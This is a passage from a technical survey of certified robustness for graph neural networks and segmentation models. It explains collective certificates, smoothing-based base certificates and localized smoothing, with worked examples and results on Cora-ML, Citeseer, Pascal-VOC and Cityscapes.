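Most work on certified segmentation since 2024 has used flat lists of classes. Massena and colleagues certify only exact classes. Anani's next paper, *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, has only two labels, important and unimportant, so there is nothing to group. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* compares its abstention rates of under 0.1% with AdaptiveCertify's 5% to 28% on Cityscapes, but its guarantee is the weaker one, against random changes.

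*Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) also studies broader classes, but without certificates. Its models classify an image by comparing it with the written name of each class. Training them to resist attacks on exact classes, such as "kit fox", left them fragile when choosing between broader ones. In these models a broad class has its own name and score, so it can be less stable than the exact classes it contains. AdaptiveCertify prevents this by adding up the votes for the exact classes within each broad class.

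## One perturbation against all outputs: collective certificates for graph nodes

SegCertify and AdaptiveCertify do not account for the fact that an attacker must use the same perturbed input against all labels. Schuchardt and colleagues published the first certificate that does in 2021 and tested it on node classification.

### One changed input for all labels

Let x be the clean input, yₙ the label of output n, and S the set of inputs that the perturbation budget allows. The attacker chooses one x′ from S to change as many labels as possible within a set T of targets. In the worst case, the number of labels in T that stay the same is

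min_{x′ ∈ S} Σ_{n ∈ T} 1[fₙ(x′) = yₙ],

where 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A collective certificate is a lower bound on this number. T can be the whole graph or any part of it. If T contains exactly the correctly labelled test nodes, dividing the bound by the number of test nodes gives a certified accuracy.

For a graph, the budget can separately limit the numbers of added features, deleted features, added links and deleted links. Schuchardt and colleagues also allow limits on the changes at each node and on the number of nodes the attacker controls. For example, someone who runs ten accounts in a social network can rewrite those ten profiles and add or cut their links, but cannot edit anyone else's profile. The certificate covers every possible choice of the ten accounts.

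Nobody can compute the minimum by trying all the perturbed graphs. Cora-ML, a citation graph of 2,810 papers, has 7,981 links, and there are about 3 × 10³² ways to delete ten of them. A collective certificate therefore starts from base certificates. Let Hₙ be the set of inputs for which the base certificate proves that label n stays the same. Then

min_{x′ ∈ S} Σ 1[fₙ(x′) = yₙ] ≥ min_{x′ ∈ S} Σ 1[x′ ∈ Hₙ] ≥ Σ min_{x′ ∈ S} 1[x′ ∈ Hₙ],

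with all sums over the targets in T. The first inequality holds because a label can never change inside Hₙ, though it may also stay the same outside. The second holds because the right-hand side gives every label its own worst input. Its value is the naive collective certificate, the count of labels certified one by one.

For example, suppose the attacker can submit only two changed inputs, a and b. One label's base certificate covers b but not a, and another label's covers a but not b. Whichever input the attacker submits, one label stays certified, so the middle quantity is 1. The naive count is 0 because neither certificate covers both inputs.

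### When a shared input is no restriction

Schuchardt and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that the last two quantities in the chain are equal for ordinary Gaussian smoothing. Each base certificate covers the ball of inputs whose distance from x is less than the label's radius. In the invented four-pixel example from earlier, the radii are 0.58, 0.47, 0.21 and 0.01. Any image at a distance of exactly 0.25 from the original lies outside the two smaller balls and inside the two larger ones, so two labels stay certified. The naive count for a budget of 0.25 is also two. An attacker who uses the whole budget, in any direction, leaves every ball whose radius is no larger than the budget, so having to use one input for all labels does not limit the attacker.

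Real attacks on different labels do conflict. One label might change only if a region gets brighter, and another only if the same region gets darker. In a graph, the attacker may have to insert a link to change one label and leave it out to change another. But a radius gives only the size a change must have, not its location or direction. So a collective certificate can improve on the naive count only if the base certificates show that different labels are vulnerable in different places.

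### Receptive fields in a graph network

A graph neural network's design provides this information. The network computes labels in layers, and in each layer every node combines its own values with those of its direct neighbours. In a graph convolutional network (GCN), the layer takes a weighted average of these values, multiplies it by learned weights and replaces negative results with zero. After one layer, a node's values depend on its neighbours, and after two layers, also on its neighbours' neighbours. With k layers, a node's label depends only on nodes at most k links away, which form the node's receptive field. This property is called strict locality.

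A paper in Cora-ML has about six links on average. If neighbourhoods did not overlap, the receptive field of a two-layer network would contain 1 + 6 + 6 × 5 = 37 papers, just over 1% of the graph. Heavily cited papers have much larger receptive fields.

Strict locality lets the defender ignore distant changes when checking a label. Restoring everything outside the receptive field of node n in an attacked graph to its clean state cannot alter the label of n. The restored graph differs from the clean one only by the changes inside the field, so if the base certificate covers those changes, the label is safe in the attacked graph too. A node whose certificate covers only five changes can therefore keep its label under an attack with a budget of 100, as long as no more than five of the changes fall inside its field.

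### A base certificate for one node

The smoothing certificate in these experiments comes from *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020). Flipping every zero and one in the data with the same probability would obscure the structure of a sparse graph. Even a flip probability of 1% would add about 79,000 random links to Cora-ML, or 28 per node, far outnumbering the real ones. The paper therefore uses a small probability for turning zeros into ones and a much larger one for turning ones into zeros.

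The guarantee is easiest to derive when the noise only deletes. Suppose it deletes each link with probability 0.4 and never adds any, and the attacker deletes r links. In a share 0.4ʳ of the noisy copies of the clean graph, the noise has deleted those same r links anyway. These copies follow exactly the same distribution as noisy copies of the attacked graph. Let p be the share of votes for the node's label on the clean graph. In the worst case, all the opposing votes, a share of 1 − p, come from these copies. On the attacked graph, the opposing share is then

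(1 − p) / 0.4ʳ,

and the label survives if this is below one half. With p = 0.99, deleting four links can raise the opposing share to 0.01/0.0256 = 39%, but deleting five can raise it to 98%. The certificate therefore covers four deleted links.

When the noise can both add and delete, Bojchevski and colleagues group the possible noisy graphs by how many of the attacker's r changed entries the noise has flipped. The ratio of a graph's probability under the clean input to its probability under the attacked one is the same for every graph in a group, so they can find the worst base model by going through the groups in order. There are r + 1 groups regardless of the graph's size, whereas the number in an earlier method could grow with the fourth power of the number of nodes.

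Using two probabilities made a large difference in their 2020 tests. For a smoothed GCN, the table gives the largest number of changed features certified for each node, averaged over the nodes.

| Chance of flipping a zero | Chance of flipping a one | Deleted features | Added features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| 1% | 60% | 9.99 | 3.38 |
| 1% | 80% | 12.65 | 4.94 |
| 0% | 80% | 18.66 | 2.14 |

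In the last row, a noisy copy of the attacked graph can match a noisy copy of the clean graph only if the noise deletes everything the attacker added. The noise deletes all three of three added features with probability 0.8³ = 0.51, and all four of four with probability 0.41, so no label can be certified against more than three additions.

Schuchardt and colleagues estimated each vote share from a million noisy copies. Because the collective certificate combines all the base certificates, they must all hold at once, and Bonferroni's correction ensures this with a probability of at least 99%. They also set the chance of adding links to zero to preserve locality. Random links would connect a node to arbitrary parts of the graph, so its smoothed label would depend on the whole graph.

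### The attacker's budget as an optimization problem

Suppose the attacker may only add features, at most B in total. The smoothing certificate depends on how many features the attacker adds in a receptive field, not on which ones. Instead of searching through graphs, one can therefore search through ways of dividing the budget among the nodes. Let

- bₘ be the number of changes at node m;
- Vₙ be the set of nodes in the receptive field of n;
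- qₙ be the smallest number of changes that the base certificate of n does not cover;
- tₙ be 1 if the attacker makes at least qₙ changes in the field of n, and 0 otherwise.

The collective certificate is the solution of this problem:

minimize |T| − Σ_{n ∈ T} tₙ

subject to Σ_{m ∈ Vₙ} bₘ ≥ qₙtₙ for every n in T, and Σₘ bₘ ≤ B,

where each bₘ is a whole number of at least 0 and each tₙ is 0 or 1.

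The first constraint allows tₙ = 1 only if enough changes fall inside the field of n, and the second limits the total number of changes. The objective is to set as many tₙ as possible to 1, so the solution gives the most damaging way to distribute the allowed changes. A node with no base certificate gets qₙ = 0 and counts as lost from the start. This is a mixed-integer linear program, meaning that the constraints are linear and some variables must be whole numbers. Standard software can solve small ones exactly.

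For example, suppose an attacker can make three changes to a graph, and three of its nodes have receptive fields that do not overlap. Each node's base certificate covers one change in its field but not two. Checked separately, no node is certified, because all three changes could fall in its field, so the naive count is 0. But changing one node's prediction takes at least two changes, which leaves too few to change another, so the collective count is 2.

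If one extra node belongs to all three fields, the attacker can break all three labels with two changes there, and the collective count drops to 0. Limiting the changes per node restores some of the advantage. With a limit of one, a change at the shared node counts toward all three fields, but the remaining two changes can complete the attack on only two labels, so one label survives.

| Receptive fields | Naive count | Collective count | Relaxed bound |
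|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| One shared node | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One shared node, at most one change per node | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The user cannot tell from the collective count which labels survive. With separate fields, the attacker can break any one of the three, so none of them has a guarantee of its own. A user who cares about a particular node still has to rely on its base certificate.

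#### The linear relaxation

The exact program quickly becomes too slow to solve. When every qₙ is 1, it amounts to choosing B nodes that lie in as many receptive fields as possible. This is the maximum coverage problem, which has no known efficient exact solution. Schuchardt and colleagues therefore let all the variables take fractional values, which turns the program into an ordinary linear program. The attacker can then make half a change or break half a label. These extra options can only lower the bound, so it remains valid.

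With three separate fields, the relaxed attacker breaks 1.5 labels in total, which leaves a lower bound of 1.5 surviving labels. Because the true number is whole, a user may round the bound up to 2, which equals the exact result in this example.

The relaxation also explains why a collective certificate can cover very large budgets. Each change at node m contributes at most 1/qₙ towards breaking each label n whose field contains m. Suppose no node lies in more than 40 fields and every base certificate covers nine changes, so that qₙ = 10. One change then contributes at most 40/10 = 4 broken labels, so 100 changes break at most 400. In a graph of 2,810 nodes, at least 2,410 labels (about 86%) survive, whereas the naive count is zero at ten changes. If the graph has a hub that lies in 1,000 fields, however, ten changes at that node may break 1,000 labels.

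#### Several kinds of change

If the attacker can delete both features and links, a single number qₙ can no longer describe a certificate. A certificate might cover two deleted features alone, or one deleted feature and one deleted link, but not two of one kind and one of the other. Schuchardt and colleagues instead describe a certificate by its Pareto front, the list of smallest combinations it does not cover.

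For example, suppose the front is (3, 0), (2, 1) and (0, 2), where the first number counts deleted features and the second counts deleted links. The label loses its certificate when the changes in its field meet or exceed at least one of these pairs in both numbers. It therefore stays certified after one deleted feature and one deleted link, but not after one deleted feature and two deleted links, because (1, 2) meets or exceeds (0, 2) in both numbers.

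To find the front, an algorithm starts from zero changes and tries larger and larger combinations until the certificate fails. It then discards any failing combination that contains a smaller failing one. This works because a certificate that covers a set of changes also covers fewer of them. The program needs extra yes-or-no variables for each combination on the front, which slows it down.

#### How good the bound is

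Schuchardt and colleagues prove that the exact program is tight when it uses the smoothing certificate of Bojchevski and colleagues. For any vote shares and receptive fields, there is a base model with those shares and fields, and a single attacked graph, for which exactly the certified number of labels stay unchanged. The proof builds this graph from the most damaging allocation of the budget. At every node that the program counts as broken, the proof uses the worst base model from the single-node proof, constructed for this graph. These models do not interfere with one another because each controls only its own node's label.

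Any better bound must therefore use more information about the network. Such information should exist, because a real graph network applies the same weights at every node, so it can hardly behave in the worst possible way at each one separately. The tightness result also does not apply to the relaxed program, which produced nearly all the published numbers.

### Results on citation graphs and text collections

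The 2021 experiments used two-layer networks on three citation graphs (Cora-ML, Citeseer and PubMed) and two graphs built from text collections (Reuters and WebKB). For each graph, Schuchardt and colleagues trained on 20 nodes per class, kept another 20 per class for validation and certified the rest, repeating everything five times. They report the certified ratio, the share of nodes whose labels are provably stable whether or not they are correct. To summarize how this ratio falls as the budget grows, they use an average certifiable radius:

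| Graph and attack | Nodes | Naive | Collective | Seconds per certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer, deleted features | 2,110 | 7.18 | 351.73 | 0.29 |
| Reuters, deleted features | 862 | 6.54 | 265.62 | 0.11 |
| WebKB, deleted features | 877 | 8.08 | 309.32 | 0.12 |
| Citeseer, added features, base certificate without smoothing | 2,110 | 17.12 | 971.36 | 0.39 |

The last row uses a base certificate that Zügner and Günnemann published in 2019. It bounds the scores of an ordinary GCN directly, without noise or votes, by replacing the network's nonlinear steps with simpler convex limits. It restricts the attacker to 21 added features per node, and the collective program used the same restriction. The gain is as large as with smoothing, which supports the claim that the program works with any base certificate.

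#### What an average of 351 means

These averages do not mean that a typical node in Citeseer can withstand 351 changes. Let ω(r) be the certified ratio for a total budget of r. The 2021 paper defines the average as

r̄ = Σ ω(r) · r / Σ ω(r),

which is the average budget, with each budget weighted by its certified ratio. A small ratio that persists to very large budgets can therefore dominate the result.

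Suppose a naive certificate covers 80% of the nodes for budgets up to 20 and none beyond, which gives an average of 10. A collective certificate covers the same 80% up to 20, then 5% for every budget up to 1,000. Its average is 383, although the only difference is the 5% of nodes that remain certified at large budgets. In 2022, Schuchardt and colleagues used a different formula under the same name, which weights each budget by the share of outputs that lose their certificate at that budget. Their formula gives 16 and 65 in this example, a fourfold gain instead of a 38-fold one.

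Even the second formula can mislead. In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) prove that, for single-label models, a trivial classifier can have an arbitrarily large average radius. They also find that improvements on easy inputs raise this average far more than improvements on hard ones.

The naive averages are low partly because of sampling. With the noise used for features, even a unanimous vote of a million copies cannot certify a node in Cora-ML or Citeseer against more than 20 deletions, so the naive count is zero for every larger budget. Ten times as many copies would raise this limit by only four or five deletions. In the collective certificate, the limit applies to changes within one receptive field instead of the whole graph.

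Results at a fixed budget are easier to interpret. With 21 deleted features on Cora-ML, just past the point where the naive certificate can no longer cover any labels, the collective certificate still covered 76.9% of the labels of a smoothed GCN. When the attacker could also delete links, the naive certificate covered half of the nodes for up to 6 deleted features, and the collective certificate for up to 39. Even so, 39 deletions amount to only one for every 72 papers in the graph.

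In a test on Cora-ML with both added and deleted features, the collective certificate covered 30% to 60% of nodes at some budgets where the naive certificate covered none.

#### The effect of the graph and the network

A graph that is easier to certify node by node is not always easier to certify collectively. Of the three citation graphs, Cora-ML had the highest naive ratios, but PubMed had the highest collective ratios. Schuchardt and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the graphs. Unlike the naive certificate, the collective certificate depends on how much the receptive fields overlap.

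Better base certificates led to better collective ones. A network using soft medoid aggregation, which combines neighbours' values in a way less sensitive to outliers, kept 88.3% of labels certified at 21 deletions, compared with 76.9% for the GCN. RGCN, another network designed to resist attacks, reached only 74%.

#### Restricting the attacker further

Limiting the perturbation at each node strengthens the collective certificate even when the base certificate does not account for these limits, because they are added to the optimization program as constraints. On Cora-ML with 1,000 deleted links (about an eighth of the total), allowing only one deletion per node more than doubled the certified ratio.

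Schuchardt and colleagues also limited the number of nodes the attacker could control, with at most 16 deleted links at each. Beyond a certain total budget, the certified ratio stopped falling, because these two limits already capped the number of links the attacker could delete. For applications such as social networks, a limit on the number of accounts an attacker controls may also be easier to justify than a limit on the total number of changes.

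#### Running time

The relaxed program usually takes little time compared with the sampling. Bojchevski and colleagues needed just under 25 minutes to compute smoothing certificates for all test nodes in Cora-ML. Schuchardt and colleagues then computed each collective certificate on Cora-ML in 2 seconds when only features could be deleted, and in 107 seconds when links could be deleted too. On PubMed, which has 19,717 nodes, a collective certificate for deleted features alone took 336 seconds.

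The exact program was far slower than the relaxed one. On one smoothed GCN, its running time rose from under a second to 94 hours for deleted features and 64 hours for deleted links as the budget grew, so the tests had to stop at budgets of 8 and 12. Within that range, the relaxed certified ratio was at most 4.3 percentage points below the exact one, and the gap seemed to grow slightly with the budget. The gap at budgets in the hundreds is therefore unknown, but it can only make the published results too low.

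### Added links and networks without small receptive fields

The collective count is the same as the naive one if the attacker can add links, because one new link can bring any two nodes into each other's receptive fields. The certificate must hold for every graph the attacker could build, so each node's receptive field has to include the whole graph, and every change counts against every label.

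The base certificates are weak here too. The noise that Schuchardt and colleagues used for links removes an added link with probability 0.4, which is less than one half, so not even a single label can be certified against one added link. Bojchevski and colleagues found that added links are the hardest change to certify in general, since most nodes have few links and a few new ones to nodes of another class can outweigh the existing links.

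Schuchardt and colleagues call added links less relevant in practice, but Bojchevski and colleagues argue that attackers often find it easier to add links than to remove them. They therefore recommend the reversal described earlier for single labels, which certifies the received graph against deletions.

The reversal also works collectively. If an attacker added at most 20 links, then deleting at most 20 links from the received graph can restore the clean one. A collective certificate for 20 deletions, computed on the received graph, therefore limits how many labels the attack can have changed. The added links may enlarge the receptive fields and lower the number of predictions it certifies, but they cannot invalidate the certificate. The defender has to assume that the attacker did not also delete links.

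Deep networks lose the advantage even without added links. On Cora-ML, the receptive fields of a five-layer network would cover much of the graph, because five layers could reach more nodes than the graph contains if neighbourhoods did not overlap. Some networks with few layers also have global receptive fields. APPNP, one of the models tested in 2021, spreads information along many steps of a random walk. Schuchardt and colleagues gave it small fields by letting each node use only the 64 nodes with the most influence on it.

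Image segmentation networks often have receptive fields that cover the entire image, in which case this method guarantees the same number of robust pixels as certifying each pixel separately. Many such networks still rely mostly on nearby pixels. Using this weaker property, called soft locality, requires a different kind of noise.

### Later use of the method

In *Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation*, Chen, Marussy and colleagues (2024) kept the program of Schuchardt and colleagues and supplied new base certificates. Their method bounds every value inside a GCN from above and below by linear expressions in the input features. The most harmful changes are then those that most reduce the score difference between the node's label and a rival label. To find qₙ, they raise the budget one change at a time until the certificate fails. The method uses no sampling,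 so the guarantee holds with certainty, and it applies to the original network instead of a smoothed one.

On Citeseer, the naive count fell to zero for budgets above 150 changed features, but the collective count was still above zero at 1,000. The new base certificates also gave higher collective results than the older ones of Zügner and Günnemann in five of six comparisons. The exception was added features on PubMed. The older certificates do not distinguish between added and deleted features, which probably explains part of the difference.

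Chen and colleagues also found that Cora did better when nodes were certified one by one, while Citeseer did much better when they were certified collectively. They describe Citeseer as having 2,995 nodes and 8,416 links, the same figures Bojchevski and colleagues report for Cora-ML, so the two names may be swapped. Either way, the ranking of the two graphs reverses under collective certification, as it did for Cora-ML and PubMed in 2021.

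Other papers extend the idea of a single shared attack to poisoned training data. They include *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024), *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) and *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026).

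## Localized noise for models that use the whole input

Segmentation networks often lack the small receptive fields that the 2021 certificate for graphs needs. Still, a network usually labels a distant pedestrian mainly from the surrounding pixels. Schuchardt and colleagues call this property soft locality, meaning that an output depends on all of the input, but mostly on a part of it.

They turned soft locality into a collective certificate with localized smoothing, a method they described in 2022 and presented at the ICLR conference in 2023. Each output gets its own noise, weak in the part of the input that matters to it and strong elsewhere. The weak noise keeps the label accurate, while the strong noise makes it provably resistant to changes in the rest of the image. To change labels all over the image, an attacker then has to alter pixels all over the image, which may exceed the perturbation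 budget.

### Smoothing an image cell by cell

If every pixel had its own noise, every pixel would also need its own set of noisy copies. Schuchardt and colleagues therefore let neighbouring pixels share:

1. Divide the image into a grid of cells.
2. For one cell, make many noisy copies of the whole image, with weak noise in that cell and stronger noise in cells further away.
3. Segment every copy, keep only the labels inside the cell, and take a majority vote at each pixel.
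4. Repeat this with new copies for every other cell, and stitch the voted cells together into one label map.

The noise grows linearly with distance. For a grid with W columns, a cell k steps away gets the standard deviation

σ = σ_min + (σ_max − σ_min) · k / W,

where k is the number of rows or columns between the two cells, whichever is larger. With 3 rows, 5 columns, σ_min = 0.15 and σ_max = 1.0, the noise is 0.15 in the cell itself, 0.32 in the adjacent cells and 0.83 four columns away. No cell gets the full 1.0.

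The grid only crudely approximates which parts of the input a network uses for each prediction. A pixel in the middle of its cell has weak noise well beyond it in every direction, but a pixel at the edge of the cell is right next to one with twice as much noise.

### Certificates for unequal noise

Gaussian noise of unequal strength needs no new theorem. Suppose the noise at input value d has standard deviation σ_d. Dividing every input value by its own σ_d turns the noise into ordinary noise with standard deviation 1, and the theorem for a single label then applies to the rescaled input. A label with a share q of the votes is therefore safe from every change δ that satisfies

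Σ δ_d² / σ_d² < Φ⁻¹(q)².

All values in a cell have the same noise, so the condition depends only on how much the attacker changes each cell. Let b_c be the sum of the squared changes in cell c. The base certificate becomes

Σ w_c b_c < η, with w_c = 1/σ_c² and η = Φ⁻¹(q)².

The weight w_c says how quickly a change in cell c uses up the label's safety margin η. With the same noise everywhere, the condition reduces to the familiar ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(q). For the 3 × 5 grid above and a pixel with q = 0.99, η is 5.41, and the values are:

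| Distance from the pixel's cell | Noise σ | Weight | Largest safe change, if only that cell changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 44.4 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 9.8 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 4.2 | 1.14 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 2.3 | 1.54 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 1.5 | 1.93 |

Such certificates already existed for models with one label, and *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) still uses the same weighted distance for them. An attacker can target a single label where the weight is largest, but when there are many labels, the weights show that different labels are vulnerable in different places, which an ordinary radius does not show.

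The proof requires the noise to stay the same when the attacker changes the image. A grid meets this requirement because the noise depends on the cells' positions, not their contents. *Intriguing Properties of Input-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* shows that several methods for choosing the noise based on the input have no valid guarantee. One remedy, used in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, is to keep the chosen noise level constant throughout a region and certify only within that region.

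Schuchardt and colleagues also list a version for ℓ1 budgets, which limit the sum of the absolute changes. It uses uniform noise between −λ and λ, with weights 1/λ and η = Φ⁻¹(q). This value of η is too large, and the correct value is η = 2q − 1. For example, take a single input value with λ = 1, and a base model that switches from label A to label B at 0.98 above the input. A has 99% of the votes and loses its majority after a shift of 0.98, but the listed formula certifies shifts up to 2.33. The error does not affect their experiments, which use Gaussian noise for images and random flips for graphs.

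### Two cells that share one budget

In an example image with two cells, the noise for each cell's labels is 0.15 inside that cell and 1.0 outside it, and every label has q = 0.99. The weights are then 44.4 inside and 1 outside, and η is 5.41 for every label. An attacker with a total budget of ε can choose any b₁ and b₂ that add up to at most ε².

To break the first cell alone, the attacker puts everything into it. This needs 44.4 · b₁ ≥ 5.41, so b₁ must be at least 0.122, and ε at least √0.122 = 0.35. To break both cells, the attacker needs

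44.4 b₁ + b₂ ≥ 5.41 and b₁ + 44.4 b₂ ≥ 5.41.

An even split, b₁ = b₂ = 5.41/45.4 = 0.119, gives the smallest total, 0.238, which corresponds to ε = 0.49. For budgets between 0.35 and 0.49, the attacker can break either cell but not both. One cell is therefore certified, although the naive count is zero because neither cell is safe on its own. As with graphs, the user does not learn which cell survives.

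The gain disappears if the strong noise removes too many votes. The table compares uniform noise of 0.15 with localized noise, first when the network ignores the distant noise and then when the distant noise lowers q to 0.95.

| Noise inside / outside | Share q | One cell breaks at | Both cells break at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 / 0.15 | 0.99 | 0.349 | 0.349 |
| 0.15 / 1.0 | 0.99 | 0.349 | 0.488 |
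| 0.15 / 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.247 | 0.345 |

In the last row, both cells break at smaller budgets than either would under uniform noise. A loss of four percentage points in the vote share is enough to cancel the gain. Localized smoothing then certifies less than uniform noise at budgets between 0.247 and 0.349, and the same at all others. The method is always valid, but it improves on uniform noise only for networks that are local enough to keep their vote shares high under localized noise.

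For a real image, a program like the one for graphs finds the worst way to divide the budget. With tₙ = 1 if the attacker breaks label n and 0 otherwise, it is:

minimize |T| − Σ tₙ

subject to Σ_c w_c⁽ⁿ⁾ b_c ≥ ηₙtₙ for every label n in the target set T, and Σ_c b_c ≤ ε².

Here a change counts in proportion to its weight, whereas the graph program counted it fully inside a label's receptive field and not at all outside. Each label also needs only one linear constraint instead of one for every point on a Pareto front.

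The budget enters as ε², so the gain grows slowly with the number of cells. If K equally robust cells did not influence one another, breaking all of them would take √K times the budget for one, which is 1.41 times for two cells and 3.9 times for fifteen.

#### Strict locality as a special case

If a label does not depend on some part of the input, the defender can add unlimited noise there without losing votes. The weight 1/σ² then falls to zero, so changes to that part do not affect the program. For tables of zeros and ones, flipping every entry outside the receptive field with probability 0.5 has the same effect.

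Schuchardt and colleagues use this to prove that the 2021 certificate for small receptive fields is a special case of the new one. In the proof, both methods use the same new variance-based base certificate. The 2021 experiments used a different base certificate, whose Pareto front does not always fit a single linear constraint, so the new method is not guaranteed to reproduce those published numbers.

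### Keeping the program small

The full program has one variable for every input value and one for every label. A Cityscapes image at half size has 1.6 million colour values and 0.5 million pixels, so its program has 2.1 million variables. Three simplifications make the program manageable, and each keeps the bound valid.

The first uses the grid. All values in a cell have the same weight, so one budget variable per cell is enough.

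The second is binning. Labels in the same cell share their weights and differ only in η. The program rounds each η down to the lower edge of its bin, so all labels in a bin lose certification together. Rounding down slightly understates a label's robustness, so it can lower the certified count but never raise it. On Cityscapes, Schuchardt and colleagues used 24 cells with 2,048 bins each, which leaves about 49,000 variables.

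The third lets tₙ take fractional values, as in the graph program. In the two-cell example, suppose each cell has 1,000 pixels and ε is 0.4. The exact answer is 1,000 surviving labels. The relaxed attacker splits the budget evenly and breaks 67% of each cell, which lowers the bound to 657.

The relaxation can count labels as partly broken even when no attack within the budget could break them. In the example with ε = 0.3, no label can be broken, yet the relaxed bound is only 1,244 out of 2,000. The method therefore first sets aside every label whose η exceeds its largest weight times ε², since even an attack concentrated entirely where that label's weight is largest would fail. It then runs the program on the rest.

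With these changes, solving the program took 1.8 seconds for a small photograph and 2.8 seconds for a Cityscapes image. A curve over many budgets requires solving the program once for each budget.

### Making all the certificates hold at once

The program combines the base certificates of all pixels, so they must all hold simultaneously with probability 1 − α. Schuchardt and colleagues compute a Clopper–Pearson lower bound on each pixel's vote share. For images, they sort the pixels by votes and allow the first bound an error probability of α/N, the second α/(N − 1), and so on up to α for the last. They justify this with Holm's procedure.

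Holm's theorem does not cover this step because it applies to hypotheses fixed in advance, for example that a pixel's share is at most 0.75. Here the votes determine the value of each pixel's bound. Suppose two labels have true shares of 0.9 and 0.6 and their votes are independent. With enough copies, the first label almost always ranks first, so its bound fails with probability up to α/2 and the other with probability up to α. The chance that at least one fails can come close to 1.5α. For N labels with clearly separated shares, it can approach α(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N). For the 41,500 pixels of a photograph in the paper's tests and α = 0.01, this sum is 11%, although real pixels seldom have such well-separated shares.

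Bonferroni's correction, which Schuchardt and colleagues used for their localized certificates on graphs, repairs the guarantee. For a pixel with 10,240 unanimous votes, it shortens the radius by about a tenth at most. They also applied the flawed step to SegCertify in their image comparisons, so the error does not obviously favour either method.

With a single-cell grid, localized smoothing becomes ordinary smoothing, and the program's result equals the naive count. Schuchardt and colleagues conclude that their method is never weaker than SegCertify, and that it can be stronger because each pixel keeps its own radius instead of the common radius σΦ⁻¹(τ). The method can still be stronger with Bonferroni's correction. To ensure that it is also never weaker, a defender has to use SegCertify's own test, in which τ is fixed in advance and Holm's procedure is valid.

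### Results on Pascal-VOC

Schuchardt and colleagues tested the method on 100 photographs from Pascal-VOC, a standard segmentation dataset, reduced to 166 × 250 pixels. The base model was a U-Net, a type of convolutional network. They trained a separate U-Net for each noise setting and used α = 0.01 in all tests.

Testing each method at a single setting is not very informative, because more noise usually means larger certified radii but less accurate labels. Each method was therefore run at many noise levels and evaluated on both mean IoU and an average certified radius. One setting counts as better than another only if it is better on both measures. The comparison includes SegCertify, with a separate radius for each pixel, and center smoothing, which treats the whole label map as one object and bounds how many of its labels can change.

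The first test used a strictly local U-Net. The modified network cuts the image into a 2 × 2 grid, blanks out everything outside one cell, labels that cell, and repeats this for the other three. With this network, the method gave the same mean IoU as SegCertify and an average radius up to 0.224 larger. Both did better than center smoothing. The test shows that the program works when locality is guaranteed, but people don't normally blank out three quarters of the image when they use a U-Net.

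The second test used the ordinary U-Net with a grid of 3 × 5 cells and 10,240 noisy copies for each cell. SegCertify also received 10,240 copies. Localized smoothing offered the better trade-off for all models with a mean IoU above 35.3%. For example, SegCertify with σ = 0.10 reached a mean IoU of 46.3% and an average radius of 0.24, while localized smoothing with noise between 0.09 and 0.20 had a mean IoU 6.1 points higher and an average radius of 0.25. The U-Net is therefore softly local enough for localized smoothing to help.

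Much of the gain comes from solving the program. With σ_min = 0.15 and σ_max = 1.0, certifying pixels one by one gave no guarantee beyond a budget of 0.45 and did not beat SegCertify with σ = 0.2. Solving the program extended the range to 1.15. The limit of 0.45 comes mainly from sampling, because with 10,240 copies and Bonferroni's correction, even a unanimous vote gives a radius of only 0.15 × 2.97 = 0.45. The collective certificate goes further because the attacker has to spread the budget over fifteen cells. Near 1.15, the budget is almost enough to break every cell, so few pixels remain certified.

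### The same number of images for both methods

In the second test, localized smoothing labelled fifteen times as many image copies as SegCertify, because each of the 15 cells needs its own 10,240 copies. Schuchardt and colleagues repeated the comparison with SegCertify also using 153,600 copies. They also tested DeepLabV3 on 50 Cityscapes images with a grid of 4 × 6 cells.

| Network and collection | Images for localized smoothing | Images for SegCertify | Mean IoU at which localized smoothing wins |
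|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net, Pascal-VOC | 153,600 | 10,240 | above 35.3% |
| U-Net, Pascal-VOC | 153,600 | 153,600 | 52.4–57.8% and above 60.8% |
| DeepLabV3, Cityscapes | 3,686,400 | 153,600 | below 21% |
| DeepLabV3, Cityscapes | 153,600 | 153,600 | below 11% |

With equal numbers of images, SegCertify outperforms localized smoothing over most of the range on Pascal-VOC. More copies help SegCertify because they raise the largest radius it can certify, which requires a unanimous vote. At the Bonferroni-corrected significance level, this radius rises from 2.97σ with 10,240 copies to 3.72σ with 153,600. Localized smoothing must therefore make up for a 25% larger radius to gain any advantage.

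The two ranges where it still does better on the U-Net lie among the more accurate models, which users would most likely deploy. But these models have weak noise and short radii, and the gap between the two ranges suggests that its advantage in either range is slight.

On Cityscapes, localized smoothing performs worse at every useful accuracy, even with 24 times as many images. At the reported speed of 1,204 seconds per 153,600 images, processing that many would take about eight hours for a single street scene. Schuchardt and colleagues offer three possible explanations, which their experiments do not distinguish. The first is that they trained the networks only on uniform noise, to save compute. The second is that the distance rule may not match which parts of the image affect DeepLabV3's predictions. The third is that DeepLabV3 may be less local than a U-Net, because it spaces out the inputs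 of its filters to cover a wider area.

Massena and colleagues left the method out of their 2025 speed comparison, citing its fifteenfold number of samples and its 1,204 seconds per image, against about 0.1 seconds for their Lipschitz network. In that network, too, all pixels share one attack budget, but no sampling is needed. The network's design limits how far the scores of all pixels together can move, and changing a pixel's label requires part of that movement. If rᵢ is the radius of pixel i, an attacker with budget ε can change the labels of a set of pixels only if the sum of rᵢ² over the set is at most ε².

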